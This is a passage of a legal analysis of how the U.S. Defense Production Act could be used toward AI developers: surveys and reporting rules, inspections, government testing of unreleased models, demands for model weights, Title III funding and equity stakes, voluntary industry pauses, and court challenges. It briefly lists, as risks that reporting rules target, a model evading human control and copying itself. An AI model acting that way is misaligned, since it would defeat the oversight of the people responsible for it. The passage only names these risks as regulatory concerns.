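Congress was less clear about how long the power lasts. The opening words of section 705 let the President use it while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the editors of the U.S. Code note that the sunset clause applies to section 705, which is not among the four sections that remain in force if the Act lapses. A developer would argue that section 705 cannot extend the President's power once the section has expired. The government would answer that this reading makes the two-year phrase meaningless, a result that courts try to avoid. The developer's argument seems slightly better, because Congress listed the exceptions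 to the sunset clause one by one. Section 706 would still let the government prosecute a company that had refused a demand before the lapse.

Commerce has also used section 705 to impose an ongoing record-keeping requirement. According to a February notice in the Federal Register (2026), anyone involved in a transaction under DPAS must keep complete and accurate records of it for at least three years. This would include a developer that accepted a rated order.

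### The November 2026 survey of manufacturers

The government mostly uses section 705 for industry surveys, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conducts. BIS's program description, *Industrial Base Assessments*, lists employment, finances, production and research among the usual subjects.

On November 16, 2026, BIS and the Pentagon began surveying about 500 companies and other organizations involved in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. They want to find out why getting printed parts approved for military use is so slow and expensive. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) reports that the survey covers equipment spending, how heavily companies use their machines, raw material supplies, and software.

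Answering the survey is almost certainly mandatory, although the announcement did not mention a duty to respond. BIS is conducting the survey under section 705, and its regulations for such surveys require every recipient to submit "a complete and adequate response" by the deadline. Commerce's general clearance for these surveys, in the Federal Register, also lists the obligation to respond as "Mandatory".

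The regulations give a company few ways to avoid responding. BIS may exempt a company that has no presence in the United States, has no connection to the subject, has been in business for less than a year, closed more than a year ago, or could not practically respond. A confidentiality agreement is no excuse, so a cloud company could not use one to avoid describing the computing cluster it rents to a developer. If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can then seek a court order.

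The Act's expiry could complicate the November survey. BIS's *Air Force Distribution Letter*, sent for an earlier survey, gave companies 30 days to respond. With the same deadline, the manufacturers' answers would be due on December 16, five days after the Act's probable expiry. If Congress let the Act lapse, a company that had not yet answered could argue that it had broken no rule while the Act was in force.

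### The reports that Biden required

President Biden used the same power more ambitiously in Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 told Commerce to collect information about "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

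The order required developers to report on their training, weights and safety tests. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power.

Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 40 percent of that speed, which is more realistic, it would take about 29 days.

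Commerce first demanded information on January 26, 2024, through a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), citing section 705 as its authority. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that developers had used fewer than 10^26 operations for all or virtually all of the models then in use.

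Under the proposal, a company would have notified Commerce every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Commerce would then have sent it questions, including some about the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. When it explained the proposal, Commerce mentioned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. If it stopped doing large training runs and had no large clusters to report, it would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

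The proposed rule would have required developers to report training runs, but not to get a license or wait before starting them. Suppose Northgate, the fictional developer, planned to start a run on May 1. It would have had to notify Commerce by April 15. If Commerce's questions arrived on April 20, Northgate's answers would have been due on May 20, almost three weeks after training began.

The public comment period closed on October 11, 2024. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce apparently never issued a final rule. There is no known lawsuit over the reporting duties, and the revocation removed the main reason to bring one.

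The repeal did not change section 705. Commerce still has its survey regulations and the authority that President Obama delegated to it in 2012, so it could send AI developers a new questionnaire without another executive order.

### Studying the industry or regulating it

Critics of Biden's order argued that Commerce was using a power to study industry as a first step toward regulating it. The dispute is partly about two sentences in section 705. The first lets the President obtain information that is necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act. Congress added the second in 2003, and under it this power "includes" obtaining information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

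The word "includes" favors the government because it makes industry studies just one of the permitted uses. But section 705 exists only to support the Act's other powers, so a demand for information should help the government decide whether to buy, finance, prioritize or allocate something, or to use another power in the Act.

Commerce tried to meet that test in 2024. It argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would increasingly build dual-use foundation models into their products. Officials therefore needed to know, it said, which companies were developing the models, whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them, and whether they were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone. This is the government's best argument, because the answers would help it decide which models the defense industry could use and what development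 to support.

Commerce weakened the argument by adding broader purposes. It wanted to know whether it had to act to ensure that "adequate safeguards are in place" against theft and misuse. BIS separately called the information vital for ensuring that AI technologies met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". The Act does not clearly let the government set safety standards for commercial models. If the government lacks that power, collecting information to enforce such standards is not part of administering the Act.

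Mehra makes the best case for the critics, arguing that the reports were better suited to designing future regulations than to producing or protecting anything for defense. Even LawAI, which doubted the critics' legal objections, agreed that the order was unusual. Earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas Biden's order required reports with no end date. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to ordinary surveys, complaining that using section 705 for them in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who owned and worked in businesses.

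The reports would also have taken more work than a normal survey. Commerce expected them to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 83 hours per report for 15 companies reporting quarterly. A response under the general survey clearance takes an average of 11 hours. But a company that can afford such a large training run can easily pay for 83 hours of paperwork. If Commerce's estimate was roughly right, this weakens Mehra's suggestion that the cost of compliance could help trigger the major questions doctrine.

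The November survey shows that a study can properly lead to new standards. The Pentagon plans to use the answers to develop common standards for approving printed parts, but those standards cover only what the military buys. In a similar AI survey, the government could ask how reliable a model must be before the Pentagon uses it. A survey meant to help the government decide which models the public may use would be much harder to defend.

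Mehra also accepts that the President could require some AI reports. Courts tend to defer to the President on foreign threats, and Mehra thinks they would probably do so if Trump made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The order would need to address specific threats and tangible defense needs. Biden's questions about the security of model weights and training could probably have met that test if he had asked them only to guard against foreign adversaries, and a court would probably have upheld them even under his actual order. The reports' indefinite duration and the broader questions about safety would have been more open to legal challenge.

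### Continuous monitoring and inspectors

Congress did not limit how often the President may require reports under section 705. Commerce could require a developer to report the computing power it uses for training every month, or even every day, and to keep the supporting logs. The DPAS rule already requires continuous record-keeping, but only for particular transactions.

A live connection to a developer's servers would be harder to justify. An official has to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand, so the government could not watch everything in case it found something. It would have a better case for requiring an automatic alert when a training run passed 10^26 operations, which would be a faster version of a report. To monitor customers' conversations with a model, it would also have to deal with their privacy claims.

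The Act gives inspections a firmer basis, because it expressly mentions "premises or property". Officials could visit a data center to count its chips, check how the company protects its model weights, or compare the company's logs with its reports. It is less clear that they could station someone there permanently, because once inspectors had the information they came for, they would need a new purpose to stay.

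If a developer refused to let inspectors in, the government would probably have to go to court. Section 705 lets a judge enforce a subpoena by ordering testimony or documents, but Congress did not mention entry to a building in that section. The government would therefore have to rely on section 706, which lets courts order compliance with any provision of the Act.

The Fourth Amendment would also limit the government's searches. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if an owner refuses to admit them, and inspectors at an AI company would probably need one too. BIS's survey regulations restate the power to inspect but contain no procedure for a visit, so Commerce should write one before sending inspectors.

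### Testing an unreleased model

Under Commerce's proposed rule, developers would have to report test results but would not have to give government experts access to their models. The government would need a broader reading of section 705 to run its own tests on an unreleased model.

Suppose Commerce wants its own experts to spend two weeks testing whether Northgate's next model can design a cyberattack. The government could call this an inspection of property, since inspecting a machine often involves switching it on. It could also argue that the model's answers are information. Section 705 is not limited to products on sale, so it would not matter that the model was unreleased.

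Northgate could object that the information would not exist until the test produced it. This objection has some force, but BIS already asks companies for forecasts in its surveys, and someone has to work those out. A stronger objection is that the test would take much more work. An employee might prepare a forecast in a few hours, whereas two weeks of testing could occupy many chips and several engineers. The more work Northgate had to do, the more the demand would resemble an order for a service, which the government would have to place under Title I and pay for.

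The government would have the best case if its experts worked for a limited time and a stated purpose, and only sent questions to a model that Northgate was already running. Its case would be much weaker if Northgate had to train a version that did not refuse requests so that the experts could see what a thief might do with the weights. That would be a retraining order, which the government would struggle to justify even under Title I.

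Testing would not delay the model's release either, because Section 705 contains no waiting period. Northgate could release the model on the third day of the test unless the government used another power to stop it.

### Are model weights "information"?

The government could argue that a weights file contains information in the ordinary sense, so section 705 lets it demand a copy. It could point to subsection (b), which shows that Congress expected officials to receive copies of company records. It could also say that its experts need the file to test how easily a thief could remove the model's safeguards.

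This argument reads section 705 too broadly, because officials can learn most of what they need without taking the file. They can ask who holds the weights, as Biden's order did, and run their tests on the developer's own machines. They can also ask for a hash, a short code calculated from the file, to check later whether the developer has changed the model. Changing even one number in the file would almost certainly produce a different code. A court could decide that demanding a copy was not "necessary or appropriate" when these options were available, though it might hesitate to overrule the President on a matter Congress left to his discretion.

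The rules on payment also count against the government. Section 705 provides for paying witnesses the usual court fees and mileage, but not for buying anything from a company. It would be strange if Congress had meant the President to use this section to acquire a developer's most valuable asset, when the government has to pay for goods it obtains under a rated order. Reading the section that way would also let Commerce collect chip designs and drug formulas for the government to use.

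In Lawfare, Rozenshtein called the move from Biden's information demands to Hegseth's apparent threat under Title I "an enormous escalation". If the government demanded a copy of a model's weights, that would be at least as large a step, even under section 705.

Whether access to the weights is an inspection or a taking depends mostly on what the government does with them. If officials examine the weights at Northgate's data center and leave without them, they have conducted an inspection. If they take a copy to a secure laboratory, finish a defined set of tests and delete it, the government could still plausibly call that an inspection, though Northgate would bear the risk of a leak. If an agency then uses the copy to translate documents or plan operations, it is no longer trying to learn about the model, and the government would probably owe compensation.

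The confidentiality rule would not prevent such use, because it forbids officials only to publish or disclose protected information. It is also unclear whether giving information to another agency counts as disclosure. In 1953 Congress explicitly barred officials from sharing certain price-control records with most other agencies, but it repealed that provision in 1992, and the general rule does not mention sharing between agencies. If Commerce obtained Northgate's weights as information, the rule might therefore not stop the department from passing them to the Pentagon, even if the Pentagon could not have ordered a copy under Title I.

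## Loans, purchases, equity stakes and voluntary agreements

A developer that would fight an order in court might do the same thing voluntarily if the government paid for it or if its competitors did it too. The government can offer money under Title III and antitrust protection under section 708. Both require the company's agreement, so many of the objections to a compulsory order don't apply.

### What Title III can pay for

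Under section 301, a government agency can guarantee a private loan, repaying the lender if the borrower defaults. Under section 302, the government can make the loan itself. Under section 303, it can make purchases, or commit to future ones to give a company a reason to build capacity now.

Congress meant loans and guarantees to fix shortages. In the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorization for the national defense* allows guarantees to reduce "current or projected shortfalls" of industrial resources, critical technology items or essential materials, and *Loans to private business enterprises* sets the same test for loans. The word "projected" lets officials act on a forecast that chips will run short.

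Before a purchase, the President must personally determine in writing that the item is essential to the national defense, that American industry would not otherwise provide it in time, and that the purchase is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get it. For a loan during a declared emergency, the President must make similar determinations and also find that the borrower will probably repay and that the interest rate is reasonable.

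Purchases to address a shortfall require an act of Congress once they pass $50 million, but this is a weak check in practice because Presidents regularly waive it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Biden waived it for certain supply chains in February 2023 and Trump waived it for energy in April 2026. H.R. 7688 would raise the threshold to $100 million and remove the need for an act of Congress, but it would also abolish the waiver.

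| What the government might fund | Tool | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A bigger factory for chip or data-center parts | Loan, guarantee or purchase commitment | The company must be a domestic source |
| Government-owned chips in a private data center | Equipment installation under section 303(e) | The data center must count as an "industrial facility" |
| Several years of access to an existing model | Purchase or purchase commitment | The President must find that industry would not otherwise provide it in time, or waive the finding |
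| A military version of a commercial model | Section 303's clause on moving commercial research into defense use | The developer must be willing to build it |
| A copy of a model's weights | Purchase | The weights must be an industrial resource or critical technology item, and the developer must be willing to sell |

A leading developer would probably not qualify for a direct loan, because the government can lend only when private money is unavailable on reasonable terms. Congress provided no emergency waiver for that rule. The corresponding rule for guarantees does not apply in an emergency, so the government could then guarantee a bank loan to a developer it could not lend to directly.

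The power to install equipment may be the most useful for AI. If the government bought chips and put them in a private data center, it would own them and would not need an allocation order to decide what ran on them.

### How much money there is

The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Act since fiscal year 2020. The total includes $10 billion for the pandemic, which probably explains why it is so much higher than Levin's figure of at least $4.4 billion. The fund that pays for Title III can carry over only $750 million in uncommitted money at the end of a fiscal year, not counting that year's appropriations. Anything above the limit goes back to the Treasury. H.R. 7688 would raise the limit to $2 billion.

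For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion, more than twice what Congress had provided since 2020. The request included $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic and critical materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

Recent awards have gone largely to energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the administration is spending $1 billion that Congress provided in July 2025. The awards include up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia. The Energy Department (2026) added up to $150 million for oil refineries in October. These awards total up to $742 million, none of it for AI computing, though data centers might benefit indirectly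 from a stronger grid.

According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress in 2003 let the President spend up to $200 million under section 303 on radiation-hardened electronics, which can survive in space or near a nuclear explosion. Title III can therefore pay for specialized computer hardware when the military needs it and the market supplies too little.

### Conditions on the money

Under Title III, the President can lend on "such terms and conditions" as the President deems necessary, and has similar freedom over purchases, which can run for up to ten years. The comparable phrase in the allocation power is contentious because the government would be imposing the conditions, whereas a company that dislikes the Title III conditions can turn down the money.

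The government could most easily obtain access and security this way. If the Pentagon bought several years of access to a model, it could require the developer to guard the weights, report large training runs and let government experts test each new version before release. All three affect whether the Pentagon can rely on what it is buying. The developer could also agree to retrain the model for military use, which the government would struggle to order it to do.

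A pause would be harder to fund. Section 303 exists to "create, maintain, protect, expand, or restore" industrial capabilities, and paying a company not to train a model does not obviously do any of these. The government would do better to attach a limit to something it was funding anyway. For example, it could pay for new chips on the condition that the developer not use them for its largest training runs until it passed a security inspection, though the developer could still use its other chips for those runs.

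A broader pause would also be expensive. Suppose Northgate, the fictional developer, expects its next model to earn $6 billion in profit over 18 months, or about $333 million a month, before newer models replace it. If a pause takes away six of those months while competitors carry on, Northgate loses about $2 billion, more than twice the $750 million the fund can carry over.

Officials could not easily hide such a payment in an inflated price for model access. Section 303(b) forbids purchases above the prevailing market price unless the government determines that it could not effectively increase the supply more cheaply, or needs the purchase to secure supplies from overseas. The emergency waiver applies only to requirements in subsection (a), so it does not cover this rule.

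A contract also constrains a developer only as much as its remedies allow. If Northgate broke the condition, the government could stop paying and perhaps recover what it had paid, but a developer expecting billions from a new model might accept that loss. Some developers would refuse the conditions. Anthropic was prepared to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million rather than give up its two prohibitions.

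### The dispute over equity stakes

The Pentagon has also started buying shares in its suppliers. In July 2025 MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company stated in its securities filings that the Pentagon was acting under section 303. The Pentagon later announced stakes in other mineral companies and, in January 2026, a $1 billion investment in the rocket-motor business of L3Harris, a defense contractor.

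Klaassen (2026) reported in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the federal government held stakes in 40 companies by November. Not all of these stakes were acquired under the Act. According to Financier Worldwide's *The legal playbook behind America's new industrial equity deals*, the government got its 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel by converting grants and other funding into shares. Some of the funding was awarded under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. Intel shareholders have sued, arguing that the government had no right to demand shares in exchange for those grants. Taylor-Kale (2026), who ran industrial policy at the Pentagon under Biden, welcomed the suit in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*.

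When CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* examined these deals, the government had taken no stake in Nvidia or AMD, which design AI chips. Instead, it took a share of their revenue from chip sales to China.

Section 303 does not mention equity. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, pointed this out at a hearing, according to Defense One. In the fullest legal criticism, *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, Harvard law student Press (2026) argues that the Pentagon seems to have skipped the required steps. Every stake exceeded $50 million, yet the President had sent Congress no written notice and disclosed no waiver.

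Press also doubts that section 303 covers shares at all. It lets the President "make provision" for purchases and for developing production capabilities, and Press thinks that in the 1950s this phrase meant making contracts. Press adds that if the section had let the government acquire interests in companies, much of the requisition power in Title II would have been unnecessary.

The Pentagon's other stated basis, its Industrial Base Fund, has a similar problem. In 2025 Congress gave the fund more than $8 billion, some of it for "investments". But that December Congress listed the ways the Pentagon could spend the fund's money and left out buying equity.

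Press's argument about procedure is strong, but a President could easily fix the defect by signing a waiver. The comparison with Title II is weaker, because requisition took property from owners who did not want to sell. MP Materials agreed to sell its shares, so a power to buy them would not have made requisition unnecessary. A better objection is that section 303 authorizes the purchase of "an industrial resource or a critical technology item", and a share in a company is neither. The government could best respond by citing the phrase about developing production capabilities, since money from a share sale can pay for a factory. Press accepts that the Pentagon may have other legal grounds, including its wide freedom to set contract terms.

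*‘This pushes the boundaries’* (Mueller, 2026), published eleven days after Press's article, described a legal opinion setting out the administration's rationale for stakes in more than half a dozen companies. Such an opinion can reassure officials, but it does not bind a court. A source quoted in *Congress rejected Pentagon office’s equity power* (Mueller, 2026) said Congress had declined to give one Pentagon lending office the power to seek equity. That gives the critics only a little support, because the office's powers are separate from section 303.

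H.R. 7688 would settle part of the dispute by allowing equity purchases under the Act within limits:

- The government could not end up with 15 percent or more of a company's equity.
- The manager of the Act's fund would first have to report to Congress that the company could not raise equity privately on commercially reasonable terms.
- Congress would receive the deal documents within ten days.
- The government would have to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible.

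The first limit would have ruled out the MP Materials deal, which Press describes as involving a stake of exactly 15 percent. The second would rule out most investments in a leading AI developer, because private investors have been eager to fund those companies.

According to Press, the Senate's defense authorization bill for 2027 would instead give equity authority to the lending office that Congress had earlier turned down, bar the use of the Industrial Base Fund for equity stakes, and limit the size of investments and the industries eligible for them. Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* that the committee's version would also create an oversight board and require briefings.

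Even a lawful stake might give the government little say over a model. A minority shareholder cannot usually halt a training run or a release. The government would need a "golden share", which carries a veto over particular decisions however small the stake. It has one in U.S. Steel and used it in 2025 to stop the company from closing an Illinois steelworks. But it obtained that share as a condition of approving, under section 721 of the Act, a Japanese company's takeover of U.S. Steel. An American developer with no foreign buyer would have to grant one voluntarily.

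### How a voluntary agreement works

Competitors that agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708 offers them a defense if the government sponsors their agreement and they follow a detailed procedure, which the U.S. Code sets out:

1. The President finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The President can then delegate the work to an official confirmed by the Senate, who becomes the sponsor.
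2. At least ten days before consulting companies, the sponsor consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. The Attorney General must also approve the consultation.
3. The sponsor issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, after public notice and with the Attorney General's approval.
4. The sponsor chairs the meetings that draft the agreement, with antitrust officials present, and announces each one at least seven days ahead. Interested people may attend unless the sponsor closes the meeting, for instance to protect classified information or trade secrets. Someone must keep a full transcript.
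5. The sponsor certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor doing without one could reasonably achieve the purpose.
6. The agreement lasts five years and can be renewed. Companies must let officials inspect their records of it, and the sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end it at any time.

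A company sued under federal or state antitrust law can then argue that it was carrying out the agreement. The company must prove this and show that its conduct fell within the agreement's scope and that the government actively supervised it. The defense fails if the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

The Pentagon is using this process to increase weapons production. In the June 2026 determination published in the Federal Register, Trump found that limited capacity and fragile supply chains in the munitions industry might impair the country's ability to produce missiles and other weapons. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial policy, had pushed for the move for nine months, according to *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026). He said voluntary agreements would let companies discuss supply problems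 and "essentially collude". *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* (CBS News) quotes a milder explanation, that the Pentagon sometimes needs companies' "collective wisdom".

Two missile makers could discuss a shortage of rocket motors at a supervised meeting, but section 708 would not protect them if they later fixed prices in private.

### Could developers agree to slow down together?

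Suppose Northgate and three competitors want to agree not to start any training run above 10^27 operations for six months, while they test whether their current models can attack power grids. Section 708 suits this plan better than Title I because it requires the President to find that conditions "may" pose a direct threat to the national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. The President would not have to show that anything was scarce or that the pause allocated anything.

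The operative text of section 708 requires only that agreements "help provide for the national defense". LawAI also thought that developers could use the section to agree on a pause. Critics could object that a slowdown is the opposite of the "expansion of production capacity and supply" in the section's heading, but the heading also mentions preparedness programs. The June determination would be a poor basis for such an agreement because its finding concerns munitions, so the President should make a new finding about AI.

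The Attorney General's test is probably the biggest legal obstacle. If the developers could deal with the danger by sharing test results or tightening security, the Attorney General could not approve a pause. So a six-month limit on the largest training runs, with an early end if the models passed the tests, would be more likely to win approval than an open-ended halt. The developers would also have to be reasonably representative of their industry, so two companies could not use the process to hold back everyone else.

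Officials could supervise the agreement, but it would be demanding work. They would need each developer's computing records to check that nobody had started a training run the agreement forbids. Participants have to agree in writing to open their records of the agreement, so the terms could require them to log their training runs, and officials could inspect the logs. Some of those records might reveal trade secrets, which the government can withhold from the public.

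If all four companies agreed to pause, each would lose fewer sales than if it paused alone. Northgate's customers, for example, could move to a competitor's newer model if only Northgate stopped. But a fifth developer would have a reason to stay out of the agreement and take the four companies' customers. Nobody has to join, and section 708 sets no penalty for leaving. American antitrust law would also put no pressure on a developer in China.

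Section 708 also does not protect companies from every kind of lawsuit. It does not cover foreign competition law, which could matter to developers that sell in Europe. It offers a defense if a customer sues for breach of contract, for example because a developer promised a better model by a certain date and then missed the deadline. But the breach must result mainly from something the developer did during an emergency to carry out the approved agreement, so a pause meant to prevent an emergency might not qualify. Section 707 might not protect the developer either, because it covers companies that comply with a rule, regulation or order, and a voluntary agreement is arguably none of these.

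Voluntary agreements are also slow to set up. The President can let a sponsor skip the ten-day consultation when an agreement is necessary after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". That exception would cover a response to an AI attack on the grid, but not an effort to prevent one. Developers worried about future models would have to start the process well before they needed the pause.

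Work on a voluntary AI agreement could still begin if the Act lapsed on December 11, because section 708 would survive, but the government could no longer offer new Title III money. The Act's definition of national defense would also expire, so the agreement's sponsor would have a weaker basis for arguing that the term includes protecting a privately owned power grid.

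## How a challenge in court would run

A developer can decline government money or a voluntary agreement, but it can't simply decline a compulsory order. It can obey, refuse and wait for the government to act, or obey while asking a judge to suspend the order. Most lawyers would probably advise the last option.

### The cost of refusing

Under section 103, willfully disobeying an order under Title I is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general federal sentencing law allows larger fines for companies, up to $200,000 or twice what the company gained from the offense. The limit based on gains could matter to a developer that defied a pause order and kept selling its model. Executives who decided to refuse could also be charged.

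The word "willfully" gives little protection to a company that refuses on principle. Courts usually take it to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Supreme Court accepted an honest misunderstanding of a legal duty as a defense, but not a belief that a known duty was unconstitutional. A developer could still argue at trial that the order was invalid, because refusing an order the President had no power to give is not a violation, but its executives would risk prison if that argument failed.

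The government would probably prefer a civil case. Under section 706, the President can ask a federal district court to order a company to comply if it has violated the Act or is about to. If the government proves its case, the court "shall" grant an injunction, and the government does not have to post a bond. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court held that judges could still refuse an injunction under a wartime price-control law with the same wording. A developer that ignored an injunction would be in contempt, and the judge could fine it every day until it obeyed.

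The government can bring such a case wherever the company does business, which for a leading developer means almost anywhere. Officials could sue first in a court they thought would be sympathetic, so a developer that expected an order would want its own complaint ready to file.

### Complying under protest

Rozenshtein, drawing on Bullock's view, thought a company resisting an order would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. It normally lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can extend it once for good cause. After that, the company needs a preliminary injunction, which can last until the final judgment. To get one, the company must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm no later ruling could repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor it.

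Section 707 makes it safer to comply first, because it would protect Northgate, the fictional developer, from customers' claims over delayed work even if the order proved invalid. A federal appeals court read this protection broadly in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). The aircraft maker had delivered airliners late, partly because officials had informally asked it to put production for the Vietnam War first, and the court overturned a jury verdict for the airline. Northgate should still insist on a properly rated order before it breaks a contract.

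The protection under section 707 has limits. In the 1960s the government used the Act to obtain Agent Orange, a herbicide for the war in Vietnam, from several chemical companies. Veterans later sued the companies over illnesses, and the companies settled for $180 million. Hercules paid about $19 million of that and asked the government to reimburse it. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that section 707 provides immunity from liability but does not require the government to reimburse a company that settles or loses anyway.

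The Court left open whether the immunity covers claims by injured people. The government had argued that it covers only claims by customers whose orders the company delayed. On that view, a developer that removed a model's safeguards would be exposed to the injury lawsuits Baker worried about. Before delivering such a model, the developer should ask for a written promise of indemnity, which a separate law lets the Pentagon make for unusually hazardous work.

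### What a judge could review

Section 709 exempts the Act's regulations from the rulemaking and hearing requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act. It instead sets a simpler requirement to publish a regulation and take comments for at least 30 days. The exemption does not mention the Administrative Procedure Act's separate chapter on judicial review, so a developer can argue that it may still sue a department for exceeding its authority or acting arbitrarily.

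A developer challenging an order should sue the department that issued it, not the President, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. In 1994 the Court held that a President who exceeds his authority under a statute has not, for that reason alone, violated the Constitution. The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied partly on the 1994 ruling in August 2026, when it rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim against Trump's government-wide ban. The district court could still stop the agencies from carrying out the ban.

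The word "deems" in section 101(a) would limit a court's review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the CIA's director dismiss an employee whenever he "deem[ed]" it necessary or advisable in the national interest. The Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for reviewing a dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that the employee could still bring constitutional claims. By the same reasoning, a judge would probably refuse to decide whether the Pentagon needed a particular model.

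The judge could still decide what the Act covers, such as whether "services" include retraining or "conditions" include a change to the supplier's usage limits. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have answered such questions without deferring to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. Courts also generally hold departments to their own regulations. A developer could therefore challenge an allocation order for which Commerce had never written the required plan, even if the developer could not dispute the military need.

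### Major questions after the tariff ruling

In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled that the President could not impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on economic powers in a declared emergency. Trump had relied on the law's power to "regulate" importation. Most relevant here, Chief Justice Roberts refused to exempt emergency and security laws from the major questions doctrine, and treated the lack of historical precedent for the tariffs as a "telling indication" against them (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*).

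A developer could argue that the government cannot avoid the doctrine just by invoking national defense, and could point out that no President is known to have used the Act to redesign an unwilling company's product. But only three justices joined that part of the opinion, and the others in the majority did not rely on the doctrine, so lower courts can still treat a national security exception as an open question. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

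The government would reply that section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act expressly lets the President require companies to accept contracts and allocate what they supply. The 1977 law, by contrast, does not mention tariffs, which are a form of taxation, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The government can also point to decades of rated orders, the Korean War metals controls and the pandemic export order.

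But an express power does not justify everything a President might do with it. The Environmental Protection Agency had an express power to regulate pollution from power plants, but in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use it to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. A developer could similarly argue that a power to allocate chips does not let Commerce decide which AI models may exist.

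The size of the demand would therefore matter. An order about one Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million is hardly a major question compared with nationwide tariffs. A licensing scheme for every large training run might be one, because it would govern a whole industry through a law that never mentions licenses. A challenge to an order that a single company retrain a model would probably depend less on the major questions doctrine than on the ordinary meaning of "services".

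Predictions about the doctrine deserve some caution. Endrias and Rozenshtein called the supply-chain-risk designation a strong candidate for it, but in September a D.C. Circuit majority held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that one of the two laws Hegseth had used authorized him to exclude Claude.

### Is training a model a form of speech?

A developer could also argue that an order to retrain its model violates the First Amendment by making the company express values it rejects. Its main precedent would be *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court returned the cases to lower courts, but it said a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer makes comparable choices when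 it trains a model to answer some requests and refuse others.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) and four other groups argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the First Amendment protects the company's design choices and Claude's safeguards. The company's training method helps this argument because Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom.

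Several justices in *Moody* doubted how far the principle extends. Justice Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it hands moderation to an AI tool that determines on its own which posts are hateful. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, early in the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. That case was about what the chatbot wrote, though, and a developer's choices during training are easier to describe as a person's expression.

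Even if training is expression, the government might win. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing the sale of TikTok, and upheld the law unanimously. It asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and whether it burdened much more speech than necessary. The Court gave considerable weight to the government's national security judgment. The Pentagon could argue that it wanted a model to perform military tasks and did not care what opinions the model expressed.

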